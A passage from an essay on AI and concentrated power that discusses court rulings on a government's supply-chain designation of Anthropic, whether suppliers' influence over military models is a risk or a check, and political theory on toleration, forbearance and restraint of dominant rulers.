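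Courts have disagreed about the government's two designations of Anthropic, which were made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

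The clerks who defied Kapp in Berlin could stop his government by staying at home, but software that an army has already installed can keep working while its supplier objects. The Pentagon also had other companies to turn to, since in 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to dominate a government, but also easier for a government to replace a company that refuses.

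The appeals court's reasoning raises a harder problem. A government has good reason to fear that a supplier able to influence its models after selling them might disable an army in the middle of a war. But the same ability might let the supplier stop a coup. If governments insist on suppliers without this ability, they will remove one of the few checks that outsiders could have on an automated army.

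Abiri concludes that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide how armies use AI, because these decisions shouldn't depend on one CEO's courage. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to set the rules, but it still needs someone who can refuse to act when the executive branch ignores them.

### Relying on the values of the strong

Hume expected people to treat his defenceless creatures gently out of humanity, but not to grant them property. The model may explain why scruples would stop there. If a minority's homes and places of worship make up 0.12 of the stock, a dominant A will leave those alone as long as its scruples are worth at least 0.02 to it. For A to leave the minority an equal share of everything, its scruples must be worth twenty times as much.

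The belief that others have a right not to be constrained could protect them more fully, because people who hold it don't weigh what they give up by holding back. Williams distinguished a moral and a political version of this belief. In the moral version, people's way of life is entirely their own business, so even social pressure on them may be wrong. In the political version, neighbours may disapprove, argue and keep their children away, but the state must not use its power to suppress the way of life. Williams thought the political version was a better basis for liberal toleration, partly because the moral one depends on an ideal of personal autonomy that many people reject.

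The political version requires less of a dominant group, so more of its members might accept it, but it protects the minority less. Williams acknowledged that liberal societies may wear away traditional religion without coercing anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could become highly persuasive. With such AI, a dominant group might turn a minority's children away from their faith without passing a law against it.

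The party that gains a decisive advantage may also be less scrupulous than most. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a race rewards countries willing to cut corners on safety or ethics, and pushes more careful countries to lower their standards to keep up. Even a tolerant winner would have to pass its values on to successors who had never needed to compromise with anyone. It could train machines to preserve those values, but a later generation would have trouble correcting any mistakes in the values.

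In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that constitutions need the support of unwritten norms. One is mutual toleration, where parties accept their rivals as legitimate contenders for power. Another is forbearance, or not using every legal power to its limit.

In 1937, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six judges to the Supreme Court, which had struck down many of his laws. The plan was legal and his party held about four-fifths of the Senate, but senators voted 70 to 20 to send it back to committee. Many Democrats thought it wrong to take control of the court. They also had less to gain by then, because the court had begun to uphold Roosevelt's laws. Some southern Democrats feared that judges he chose would threaten segregation.

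Norms of this kind depend partly on a balance of power. A party that packs a court shows its rivals how to do the same once back in office, so parties that expect to take turns have a selfish reason for forbearance. A party that never expected to lose office would have only its principles to restrain it. Levitsky and Ziblatt also acknowledge that American parties learned to tolerate each other after they had stopped fighting over Black southerners' rights. White politicians could treat one another as legitimate rivals partly because they had excluded Black voters.

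Fearon has remarked that liberal thinkers never relied on rulers being virtuous. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, wrote in 1788 that government would need no controls if angels ruled. He wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. But the same year he told Virginia's ratifying convention that no form of government could keep people free if they had no virtue. Judges can't restrain a president if nobody will carry out their rulings, and a legislature's control of the budget means little if officials spend money it hasn't approved.

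Weingast's model can be used to estimate how much virtue citizens might need. In the earlier example, if group B never expects to be the ruler's next victim, helping group A overthrow him leaves B worse off by 11 in total and A better off by 39. If B can count on A to resist too, it will help as long as it cares about A's losses a little more than a quarter as much as its own.

In Weingast's model the ruler can be entirely selfish, because moderately decent citizens would remove him if he abused his power. They can do this only while he depends on them enough for their resistance to bring him down. Once he is dominant, restraint requires much more than moderate decency, because his scruples must outweigh everything he could gain and his successors must share them.
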